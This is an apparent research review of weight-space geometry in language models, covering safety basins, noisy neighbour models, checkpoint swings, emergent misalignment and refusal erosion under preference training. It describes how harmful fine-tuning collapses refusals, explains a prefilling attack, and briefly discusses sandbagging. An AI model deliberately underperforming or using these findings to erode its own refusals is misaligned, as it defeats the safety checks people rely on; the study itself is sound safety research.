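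The basins appeared as models grew. In a model with half a billion weights, scores changed smoothly with distance from the original weights, with no flat region. Basin size also depended on the ability tested. In the Llama and Qwen models, refusal and general knowledge lasted to about the same distance, but programming failed sooner. In the Mistral model, refusal failed much sooner than general knowledge. At some distances, the Mistral model is therefore less safe but would still score normally on a test of general knowledge.

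Each curve shows only one random direction, so Chen and colleagues added a statistical test. For Qwen2.5-7B with a noise scale of 0.01, they have 99% confidence that the refusal score stays unchanged in more than 90% of directions. This level of confidence requires only 44 random directions if the score stays unchanged in all of them. If only 90% of directions left the score unchanged, the chance of drawing 44 such directions in a row would be $0.9^{44}$, which is just under 1%.

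A model's outputs can change even when its score doesn't. Inside the basin, the models often phrased their solutions differently but reached the same final answer. The loss can also change. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still gives that answer, but its loss on that example rises from 0.11 to 0.51. When Chen and colleagues used benchmarks based on probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, the flat floor disappeared and the curves were smooth.

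The models had no basin along the worst direction. The smallest step plotted destroyed every tested ability in every model.

### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues described a similar region for safety in 2024. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work and defines a safety basin as the connected region around a model's weights where the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) stays below a threshold. At the edge of the region, the rate rises abruptly.

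Peng and colleagues also introduced a score for the size of this region, called VISAGE. Let $S(\alpha)$ be the attack success rate after the model has moved a distance $\alpha$ along a random direction, and let $S_{\max}$ be 100%. Then

$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-a,a)}\big[S_{\max}-S(\alpha)\big],\qquad S(\alpha)<S_{\max}$$

A higher score means the model stays safer as its weights change. Bach and colleagues averaged over 100 random directions and chose the range $a$ separately for each model, so the scores are easiest to compare within one model family.

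They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 harmless examples of instructions and answers, using different methods to choose them from a set of 15,000. One method was to pick the examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that would change the weights most. The table gives the VISAGE score and the attack success rate in per cent.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B: VISAGE | Attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: VISAGE | Attack success |
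|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1 | 67.7 | 3.2 |
| Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8 | 59.3 | 4.9 |
| Random choice | 57.0 | 12.7 | 52.8 | 9.8 |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4 | 48.9 | 15.1 |

In both models, attacks succeeded more often when the basin was smaller. Part of this is built into the VISAGE score, since a model that is less safe at its own weights is usually less safe nearby. The Qwen model's attack success rate rose by 16 points at its own weights. If it had risen by the same amount everywhere, VISAGE would have fallen by 16 points. It fell by 30, so roughly half of the drop comes from safety failing after smaller changes to the weights.

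### The directions that fine-tuning takes

Developers don't change models by adding noise, so the size of a basin matters only if it helps predict the effects of the changes they do make. Chen and colleagues tested whether it does, using Qwen2.5-7B. They took the difference between its weights and those of a fine-tuned version, then moved the model's weights in the direction of this difference by the same distances as in the noise tests.

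Changing the weights in the direction of the official long-context version, which they treat as fine-tuned on data similar to the original model's, had much the same effect as adding random noise. In the direction of a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a common set of instructions and answers, the basin was narrower and its edge steeper. In the direction of a version they trained for ten steps on harmful requests, refusals collapsed quickly, while scores for general knowledge, mathematics and programming held up about as well as they did under random noise.

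Ordinary ability therefore stays flat along a straight line from a safe model to an unsafe one. This is the same pattern as in the hypothetical refusal example for merged models, but observed in a real language model. Random changes would not have revealed it, because almost all random directions around the same model leave refusal intact.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the size of the basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, including an attacker's. The proof concerns a smoothed model, whose score is the average over many noisy copies. If this average is $p$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the usual bound of this kind says that moving the weights a distance $r$ in any direction leaves it no lower than

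$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p=0.99$, a move of length $\sigma$ leaves at least 0.91, but a move of $3\sigma$ guarantees only 0.25. Fine-tuning that changed each of seven billion weights by just 0.00001 would move the model by 0.84, or $84\sigma$ for a noise scale of 0.01. At that distance the bound is useless, even though the noise used to measure the basin travels about a thousand times as far.

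### Neighbours with different strengths

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked at the same kind of neighbourhood and found variety. They added noise to Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, using a noise scale of 0.005, and asked how many neighbours did better than the original. They call this share the solution density. For a task score $s$ and a margin $m$, it is

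$$\delta(m)=P\big[s(\theta+\varepsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big]$$

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of neighbours that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share also rose with model size when Gan and Isola counted only neighbours that beat the original by several points.

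A density near one half is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose $s$ is a smooth score, $g$ is its slope at the original weights, and $H$ is the matrix of its curvatures. Noise changes the score by about $g\cdot\varepsilon+\tfrac12\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon$. The first term is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the second barely varies from one draw to the next, it is close to its average, and

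$$\delta(0)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma\,\mathrm{tr}H}{2\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}H$ is the sum of the curvatures. A model at the top of a steep peak has a large negative $\mathrm{tr}H$ and a small slope, so its density is close to 0. When the slope matters more than the curvature, the density is close to ½, because half of all random directions lead uphill. Pretraining doesn't optimise a model for any one task, so there is usually some slope left. By this reasoning, the rise from 0% to about 60% mostly means that noise has stopped damaging the larger models, which agrees with the basins that Chen and colleagues found. The excess over one half may come from neighbours that tie with the original, since $\delta(0)$ counts these too, or from the original sitting in a slight valley of the task score, as Gan and Isola propose.

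They then tested whether the same neighbours did well on every task. They scored 500 neighbours on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, ranked the neighbours on each task, and computed the correlation $C_{jk}$ between the rankings for each pair of tasks. Spectral discordance is one minus the average correlation over the $M$ tasks:

$$\mathcal D=1-\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j\ne k}C_{jk}$$

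Discordance is 0 if every task ranks the neighbours in the same order, and 1 if the rankings are unrelated on average. With seven tasks it can reach 1.17, which would mean that neighbours good at one task tend to be bad at others. Discordance rose steadily with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the neighbours of large models are specialists.

Discordance could also be higher for large models without any neighbour being a specialist. If noise damages a small model, its scores on all tasks fall together, so the rankings agree and discordance is low. If noise does little to a large model, the remaining differences between neighbours may be partly luck on particular test questions. Luck on one task is unrelated to luck on another, so discordance would approach 1. Ranking the neighbours on two halves of the same task could separate the two explanations, because real specialists would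 rank similarly on both halves.

A smaller experiment by Gan and Isola shows real variety more clearly, and in this case it came from variety in the training data. They trained a simple network to continue curves such as lines, waves and steps, then made 1,000 copies with random noise added to the weights. When the training data contained many kinds of curve, the copies continued the same opening in many different ways, but when it contained only straight lines, nearly all the copies drew the correct line. Without any training, small changes to the weights had almost no effect on the output.

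### What the improvements consist of

Gan and Isola used the noise in a training method called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on 200 examples of a task, keeps the best 50 and answers each new question by a vote among them. RandOpt often matched or beat reinforcement learning. It raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which has seven billion weights, from 65% to 85% on Countdown.

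Much of the improvement can be superficial. Gan and Isola analysed the vote of 50 neighbours of a three-billion-weight model on GSM8K. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had found the right answer but written it in a format that the marking program rejected, and the vote fixed this. On another 12.3%, the original answer was wrong and the vote was right. So about three fifths of the newly correct answers came from formatting. The split could be different for a single neighbour.

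The vote also has an effect of its own. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and then looked for the simplest change that would produce them. Adding noise to only one layer block was enough for much of the gain on Countdown. They then left the weights alone and added noise to the scores that a language model gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. Each copy of the model added its own fixed set of random numbers, so it always slightly favoured some words over others.

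They compared this with noise in the weights and with a plain vote among 50 random samples from the unchanged model. The table shows accuracy in per cent for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, MBPP contains short programming problems, and the chemistry task is to identify the class of a reaction.

| Task | Original | Noise in weights | Noise in output | Plain vote |
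|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| MBPP | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| Chemistry | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

Across four models and seven tasks, output noise and weight noise showed no statistically significant difference in 22 of 28 comparisons. Output noise was better in three of the others and worse in three. Most of these gains therefore do not require changing the weights, and in a strong model a plain vote does nearly as well.

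Choosing the best copies first helped weaker models. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 33.2% with noise in the weights and 40.4% with noise in the output, compared with 24.9% for the plain vote. Choosing can only help if a copy that does well on the 200 examples tends to do well on new ones, so the copies have some lasting differences. But those differences can be trivial. On the chemistry task, the same model went from 6.3% to 31.9% with either kind of noise, exactly the score of a program that always names the most common class of reaction.

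Single neighbours also showed much smaller gains on new questions. The best neighbour of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown beat the original by 11 points on the examples used to choose it, but by only 2.4 points on others. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores produces this kind of gap. If luck alone gave each score a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 5,000 equally good models would score about 11 points above average.

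Dufour and colleagues also tested whether the neighbours are connected. They averaged pairs of the chosen neighbours, keeping the norm the same, and measured accuracy on 200 new questions. Accuracy was 69.8% at the midpoint and 69.7% at the ends, so there was no barrier in accuracy. For pairs of random neighbours, it was 69.3% at the midpoint and 69.4% at the ends. Connectivity therefore did not distinguish the chosen neighbours from the random ones.

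Averaging all 50 chosen neighbours into one model gave an accuracy of only 68.4% on Countdown, barely above the original's. They argue that this is further evidence against a region of experts, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the averaged model should behave like the original whether or not the neighbours are experts. The 50 changes point in almost perpendicular directions, so averaging mostly cancels them and leaves the model about seven times closer to the original than any of the neighbours is.

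They explain the similarity between the two kinds of noise by proposing that small changes to the weights act mainly by shifting the output scores. At a noise scale of 0.001, a first-order approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred next word. This fell to 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density and discordance at 0.005, where the approximation fails for most changed words. The re-examination is therefore a strong challenge to their explanation of why RandOpt works, but a weaker one to their measurements of the neighbourhood.

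Dufour and colleagues tested image models under distribution shift. They added noise to the weights of a large pretrained network, retrained only its final classifier, and measured accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy. Having the best noisy copies vote improved accuracy by 1.0 point on satellite photographs from regions with poor results and by 0.3 points on photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds. Adding noise only to the final class scores improved accuracy by 6.2 and 5.0 points, respectively. Most of that improvement came from correcting how often the classifier chose each label, so there was little sign that nearby weights produced better features for the shifted images.

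### Why some behaviours are easy to hit

If noise does turn up models with a new behaviour, they may be common enough to find because the original model already has the ability and needs only a small change to show it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) suggest this in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They trained a single vector for each layer of a model and added it to the layer's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes, using the same vector for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this worked as well as a standard fine-tuning method with many more trainable numbers.

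Gröger and colleagues then measured how far one can alter such a push before it stops working. Across nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, at least 90% of the effect remained when they scaled the push to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained size, or turned it by up to 34 degrees. They call the set of pushes that work an actualizing region. Pushes from different seeds lay in the same region, and the weakest point on the straight line between two of them typically kept 99% of the effect. The result concerns neither weights nor loss, because these regions are in activation space and they judged connection by behaviour.

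On this account, random noise in the weights produces an expert when it happens to push the activations into the right region. Gröger and colleagues checked this by making 300 noisy copies of each model, keeping the best 20 and testing them on new examples. On GSM8K they found experts in 12 of the 18 models. But on average only a fifth of the 20 copies still outperformed the original model, which again suggests that much of the apparent improvement was luck.

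Across the nine behaviours, the search found no experts in the quarter of cases with the narrowest regions, but found an expert in 17% of cases with the widest. Among the eight models in which it found any experts, region size and the share of experts had a correlation of 0.43. Experts are easier to find when their regions are wide, as the explanation predicts, but the correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained.

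For safety, this would mean that how easily noise changes a behaviour depends on the behaviour as well as the model. Nobody has shown how wide the regions are for conduct such as deception. Gan and Isola discuss the related case of sandbagging, in which a model is trained to do badly on purpose. Earlier work argued that noise can restore such a model's performance. Gan and Isola doubt that this explains their own results, because noise also improved the OLMo-3-7B base model, whose training data and methods are public and contain no deliberate sandbagging.

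### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the conflict comes from the scale of the differences being studied. The curves of Chen and colleagues run from full ability to total collapse, so a difference of two points is barely visible on them, while Gan and Isola study differences that small. The tasks also differ in how easily noise can change the result. A well-trained model is far more likely to refuse a blatantly harmful request than to comply, so it still refuses after small changes in its probabilities. In a long calculation, two continuations may be almost equally likely at many steps, and a tiny change can switch which one the model chooses. The statistical test by Chen and colleagues measured refusals, so it doesn't contradict a spread of scores in mathematics.

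A disagreement remains, though, because Chen and colleagues write that benchmark scores inside the basin are literally unchanged, and their tests include GSM8K. If neighbours differ by even a few points on GSM8K, this claim can only be approximately true.

A steady training loss would not settle the matter either, because it is an average over everything in the training data. If task $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the data and has loss $L_k$, then

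$$L=\sum_k p_kL_k$$

A flat basin can contain models with different strengths because changes in loss on different tasks can cancel out. If the loss on one task rises by 0.1 and the loss on an equally common task falls by 0.1, the total loss stays the same. Gan and Isola likewise say that the loss on single tasks can slope steeply even where the pretraining loss is flat.

Still, the noise experiments found modest differences among neighbours, often a few points on a test. None of the seven tasks in *Neural Thickets* tests safety, and the refusal tests used obviously harmful requests. Whether to refuse a borderline request is a close call, so noise could affect it more the way it affects a long calculation than the way it affects the refusal of a blatant request.

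### Flatness at equal loss

If noise affects some models more than others, it might also help to choose between two models with the same loss. The Hessian trace, a common measure of flatness, is closely related to these experiments. It adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction, and it determines how much noise raises the loss on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(\theta+\varepsilon)-L(\theta)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_L$$

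Here $H_L$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. With a noise scale of 0.005 and a trace of 8,000, the loss rises by 0.1 on average. The trace describes typical directions, so a model with a small trace can still have a direction in which a short step ruins the model.

The flatness hypothesis is that, of two models with equal loss, the flatter one will do better on other tasks. There is already reason to doubt it, because rescaling a model's weights can change its flatness without changing its behaviour, and sharpness was a poor guide to how BERT models handled unusual sentences. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a test on fine-tuned language models. Under this test, the hypothesis is refuted if flatness does not help rank models with the same loss. The researchers compare runs with the same learning rate (the step size) and batch size, because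 both settings can affect flatness and quality. Among these runs, models with lower validation loss generally gave better answers, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. At the weaker end of that range, loss leaves much of the ranking unexplained, and flatness or something else could account for it.

Flatness can also help predict what happens when someone changes a model further. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports experiments with a training method that favours weights whose close neighbours also have low loss. After fine-tuning, models trained this way kept more of their earlier abilities, although their pretraining loss wasn't always better. In a model with a billion weights, the method reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets and one set of general instructions, but not after fine-tuning on a music dataset. The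 researchers attribute the benefit to lower curvature along the direction that fine-tuning took. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the damage depended on the direction of fine-tuning.

Pretraining loss can be a poor guide to how well a model performs after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in the strength of weight decay during pretraining. After fine-tuning, a model with a pretraining loss of 2.621 did noticeably better on reasoning tasks than one with a loss of 2.609. Even a model with a loss of 2.706 did better than the 2.609 model. The losses were not equal and the comparison did not vary flatness directly, so it shows only that a model with slightly lower pretraining loss can do worse after fine-tuning.

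It is also unclear what makes a model sharp. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that this also makes the model harder to adapt later, and relates the effect to increased sharpness. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) tested whether this reduction increases sharpness. It continued training a model with three billion weights, once with a constant learning rate and once with a rate that fell to zero. Sharpness changed similarly in both runs, contrary to the study's earlier results. The researchers suggest that 2,000 further steps, after almost four million, may have been too few to reveal a difference.

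## Checkpoints from a single training run

Two checkpoints from one run differ only by the training between them. Comparing them is a more realistic test of whether neighbouring models behave alike than adding random noise, which moves a model in directions that training would almost never take. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed language models through pretraining and found that some abilities vanish and return while ordinary benchmark scores hardly change. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of one checkpoint that behaved almost identically until the same further training made them behave differently. Neither group measured the loss along paths between the models it compared, so the evidence that such models are connected comes from other work, mostly on averaging checkpoints.

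### Abilities that come and go

Wen and colleagues tested OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). Both models' developers have published many pretraining checkpoints. The pretraining text is in random order, so a change of subject matter can't explain a change in behaviour.

Most of the tests pair the right answer with a tempting wrong one. For example, one prompt gives solved arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that copies the pattern gives the next number in the series instead of the correct answer, 8. The table gives an example from each test.

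| Test | Prompt | Tempting answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Film reviews with good and bad labels swapped, then "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Algebra problems that all have the answer 83, then one that doesn't | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truth | Obvious truths and falsehoods, then "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
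| Intuition | A bat and a ball cost 110 cents and the bat costs 100 cents more; the price of the ball | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Persona | Unremarkable facts about Hitler's life, then a question about his doctor's name | None | Theo Morell |

On the test with successive sums, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Each interval added less than 1% to the training so far. The test compares the probabilities of the two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 0% means the model favoured the pattern every time.

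Wen and colleagues call these swings mode-hopping. Here "mode" means a way of answering, whereas in mode connectivity it means a well-trained setting of the weights.

Scores on the persona test also swung widely. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B could name Hitler about 90% of the time, but its score on the follow-up questions ranged from 20% to 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The test has only five questions, so a single question can change the score by 20 points, but that is too little to explain a 75-point range. The 7-billion-weight model's scores varied less on some tests because it kept giving the wrong answer. On one that involved counting letters, its score stayed near 0% throughout pretraining.

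The effect of fine-tuning also varied between checkpoints. Wen and colleagues tested for emergent misalignment, which is broad misconduct that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. They fine-tuned many checkpoints on the same programs with security holes, then measured the change in the probability of misaligned answers to questions about ordinary life, such as what to do when fed up with one's husband. The change switched sign repeatedly along the run, so fine-tuning left some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. Developers who tested neighboring checkpoints could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

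### Whether the swings are noise

Scores can vary between checkpoints for mundane reasons, and Wen and colleagues checked several. They ran ten common benchmarks the same way, and those scores were stable. They also found that changes in score on a set of film reviews correlated strongly with changes on paraphrases of the same reviews, which would be unlikely if each score were mostly chance.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks also fluctuate during training, though less. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tracked models with up to 13 billion weights, trained on Japanese, English and computer code. Scores rose and fell between checkpoints in eight of nine kinds of task. Late in training, the models' answers to many individual questions still switched between right and wrong, and larger models were not consistently more stable.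 But over the last fifth of the largest model's checkpoints, the standard deviation of its multiple-choice scores was only 2.9 points, small compared with a fall of 81 points.

The swings in accuracy could also be an artifact of the metric, since accuracy can change sharply when the probability of the right answer only falls from 0.51 to 0.49. Wen and colleagues therefore also plotted the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and this difference swung as well.

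They then tested whether the model's answers fluctuated from one training step to the next. Starting from a saved checkpoint of OLMo3-32B, they took one more step on randomly chosen pretraining text, with various batch sizes and with learning rates up to 0.01. The answers hardly changed. This rules out rapid fluctuation but not slow drift. If each batch held 10 million tokens, checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart would be separated by 2,000 steps, and a change of 0.05 points per step in the same direction would add up to 100 points.

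A checkpoint's mode can also differ between tasks. When the labels were flipped, scores on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and scores on reviews had almost no correlation with scores on sorting questions by topic. The correlations were higher in larger models. Even so, a checkpoint's resistance to one tempting pattern is weak evidence that it will resist another.

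### Averaging checkpoints

If the swings came from the weights bouncing around a good solution, averaging several checkpoints should remove them. Developers already average checkpoints to get better models, and the usual explanation is that the loss near the end of training is shaped like a river valley. Let $u$ be the position along the valley and $x$ the position across it. Then

$$L\approx\ell(u)+\tfrac12hx^2$$

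where $h$ is the steepness of the walls. Training slowly moves the weights down the valley while the randomness of the batches throws them from side to side. Two checkpoints at $x$ and $-x$ each have an extra loss of $\tfrac12hx^2$, while their average lies on the valley floor and has none. With $n$ checkpoints scattered independently around the floor, averaging divides the expected extra loss by $n$.

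Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, checked this picture on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They measured the validation loss along the straight line between neighbouring checkpoints, 500 steps apart, late in pretraining. The loss was clearly lower in the middle than at either end, so there was no barrier. When each endpoint was an average of eight checkpoints, the loss fell all the way from the earlier average to the later one.

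Averaging also works over much longer stretches of training. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), from ByteDance, reports that averaging raised the programming score of a model with 100 billion weights from 54.3 to 61.6. The best spacing between checkpoints for a model of that size was about 80 billion tokens, and ten checkpoints at that spacing span 720 billion. But for a smaller model early in training, at 204 billion tokens, averaging checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart gave a worse model than not averaging.

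The benefit of averaging checkpoints depends on the learning rate. *WSM* (2025) relates averaging to lowering the learning rate, since both reduce the noise in the weights. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports gains of 2 to 4 points from averaging while the learning rate was constant, and smaller gains once the rate began to fall. Its developers chose an averaged model as the base for post-training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that averaging checkpoints from the final phase of training produced no model that was better across the board.

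Wen and colleagues averaged five consecutive checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, chosen along the swinging curves. Averaging reduced the swings on the tests with successive answers but did not eliminate them. An argument by Nishida and colleagues may explain why. If the checkpoints are close enough together that a score changes roughly linearly between them, the averaged model's score is about the mean of their scores. Two successive averages share four of their five checkpoints, so their scores differ by at most a fifth of the largest difference between single checkpoints. On the sums, that would leave steps of up to 16 points. Averaging would then smooth the curve without moving it towards the right answer.

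### Whether these checkpoints are connected

Because averaging works, neighbouring OLMo3 checkpoints are probably linearly connected by 2 trillion tokens of training. If they are, a model that does sums and a model that copies the pattern lie on one straight low-loss line. This would be an exception to the idea that models joined by such a line use the same features, and Lubana and colleagues' conjecture leaves room for such exceptions. But Zhou and colleagues measured the loss on a far smaller model, and the other results are benchmark scores. The OLMo3 checkpoints are public, so it would be easy to test this directly by averaging the 81% model with the 0% model in various proportions and measuring both the loss and the answers.

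It is also unclear how closely the losses match, because Wen and colleagues don't report them for the checkpoints they compare. The overall loss of these runs looks smooth, but as with the noisy copies, a steady total can hide changes on particular kinds of text. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that the loss on individual texts can rise and fall suddenly while the loss on the whole corpus declines steadily. Passages in which a simple pattern points to the wrong answer are presumably rare, so even a large change in the loss on them would barely change the total.

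### Two checkpoints after post-training

Developers don't usually release a model straight from pretraining, so the swings matter more if they persist after post-training. Wen and colleagues picked two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. They trained both on worked mathematics problems and then tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%.

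In a separate experiment, both checkpoints were trained on 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples, then tested with a prefilling attack. The attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue, so a model that refuses only in its opening words will fail. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of the time and the later one 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better on both tests than the final checkpoints of pretraining and of mid-training, a later stage on selected data.

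This result is useful because the low-compute tests predicted which checkpoint would resist an attack that they didn't include. But Wen and colleagues chose these two checkpoints because they were extreme, and tried only a few others nearby. They would need to try many more to show how well the tests predict safety in general. The two checkpoints also aren't matched on loss. The later, less safe one was trained on 400 billion more tokens, so its pretraining loss may well have been lower.

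### Competition for capacity

Wen and colleagues explain mode-hopping by limited capacity. Early in training, a network learns shallow rules such as continuing a series. More general methods must then compete with these rules for a limited number of weights, and the data in each stretch of training may determine which prevails. In a May 2026 blog post, they also described the modes as distinct algorithms run by distinct circuits.

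One piece of evidence is that larger models gave the right answer more often, but they had no advantage when Wen and colleagues compared models by the computing power used to train them instead of by tokens. The other evidence comes from an experiment on the sums, in which they continued training an intermediate checkpoint on three selections of pretraining text: a random one, one from stretches that had encouraged pattern-matching in the original run, and one from stretches that had encouraged the right answer. The model kept swinging with the random text, while each of the other two selections held it near the behaviour its text was chosen to encourage.

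So the data matter, even though they all came from one shuffled collection, but the experiment doesn't show that capacity is the reason. Suppose every checkpoint can both do the sum and continue the series, and the answer depends on which has the higher score. As with the hypothetical merged model that stops refusing, a modest shift in these scores could take the probability of the right answer from 88% to 12%. Continuing the series gives the wrong answer to every question, so most of the answers would flip together. The model wouldn't have to lose and rebuild a circuit, which makes it easier to understand how accuracy could recover to 81% within 20 billion tokens. Looking for a trace of the right answer inside the checkpoint that scored 0% could distinguish the two explanations, but the published tests measure only outputs.

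General measures of complexity didn't predict which checkpoints would score well. Wen and colleagues computed several from the networks' activations and gradients, including sharpness, and correlated them with the scores. Choosing the best layer for each measure gave average correlations between 0.35 and 0.56 in absolute value, but choosing the best layer for random numbers gave 0.4.

Flatness has predicted performance better in comparisons between optimisers. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, curvature had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the ability to follow instructions across eight models fine-tuned with AdamW or Muon, compared with −0.36 for loss. *Nexus* (2026) describes an optimiser that reaches the same pretraining loss as AdamW but gives better results on later tasks. At one point in training, the largest curvature was 1.6 with this optimiser and 8.3 with AdamW.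 But the optimiser is also designed to bring the weights closer to the best solution for each task, so its advantage may not come from flatness.

### Refusal erosion

The checkpoints that Wen and colleagues compared already behaved differently on at least some tests. Lu and colleagues asked whether models that score alike can still respond differently to further training. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a model with a billion weights, after 49 billion tokens of training. They then trained six branches from it for another 500 million tokens, each on a different kind of text: general web pages, web pages filtered differently, mathematics, synthetic textbooks, discussion of how AI should behave, and safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts.

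Every branch then received identical supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples of instructions and answers, including some refusals. Afterward, the web and safety branches differed by about one point on refusal, general ability and following instructions. All six branches were within a few points of each other.

Next came direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. The pairs rewarded helpfulness, and the training made every branch refuse fewer harmful requests. Lu and colleagues call this loss refusal erosion. If $R$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, then

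$$E=R_{\text{before DPO}}-R_{\text{after DPO}}$$

The table compares erosion instead of final refusal rates because final rates also depend on how often each model refused at the start. Erosion is given in percentage points on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three seeds. The first column shows the original checkpoint with no extra pretraining.

| Requests | No extra text | Web text | Safety text |
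|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest (unsafe) | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

After DPO, the web branch's average refusal rate fell from 89.5% to 57.3%, and the safety branch's from 88.2% to 64.2%. Before DPO, a developer would have had a slight reason to prefer the web branch, which ended up less safe. About two thirds of the difference between these drops comes from XSTest, so its size depends heavily on which requests are tested.

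The safety branch also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous, and it scored 0.9 points lower on tests of general ability. Classifier scores for the harm in the answers showed at most a weak difference between the branches.

Most of the other kinds of text gave little consistent protection. The synthetic textbooks helped on some requests. The discussion of AI behaviour did not help reliably, even though it contained more refusal phrases than the safety text, so the protection probably doesn't come from copying such phrases.

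### Order, reinforcement learning and dose

To test whether the safety text had to come last, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. DPO removed an average of 20.9 points of refusal across the three sets when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first, about as much as if the model had never been trained on it. Because both branches trained on the same text, total exposure can't explain the difference.

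The effect also appears without DPO. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a program checking the answers. The two branches reached similar accuracy, 59.4% and 58.7%, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. After training on a second arithmetic task, refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. Neither task involves refusal, so these losses were side effects of the training.

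In a repeat of the DPO experiment with Pythia, another model with a billion weights, erosion was 25.3 points for web text and 10.5 for safety text. The branches were less closely matched beforehand, with the safety branch starting almost 5 points lower.

The protection weakened when the final text was smaller relative to the training before it. In the original experiment, the text was 1% of the earlier training. When Lu and colleagues started from a checkpoint at 504 billion tokens, where the same text was 0.1%, the protection fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, with a standard deviation of 4.5. At 4 trillion tokens, the protection was about 0.5 points. Shortening the text also weakened the protection, although a share of 0.1% still gave a clear benefit at the original starting point.

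A real final stage can be larger than this. *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) notes that the released version of the same OLMo model finished with 50 billion tokens of selected data, about 1.25% of the 4 trillion before it. Lu and colleagues saw an effect in that range, but they didn't test a share that large on a model with that much earlier training.

### What the matched scores leave out

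Lu and colleagues did not report the branches' pretraining losses. The branches finished training on different text, so each probably has a lower loss than the others on the kind of text it finished on. They could have equal losses on web pages but unequal losses on discussions of harm, so whether they are equally good low-loss solutions depends on which text is used to measure the loss.

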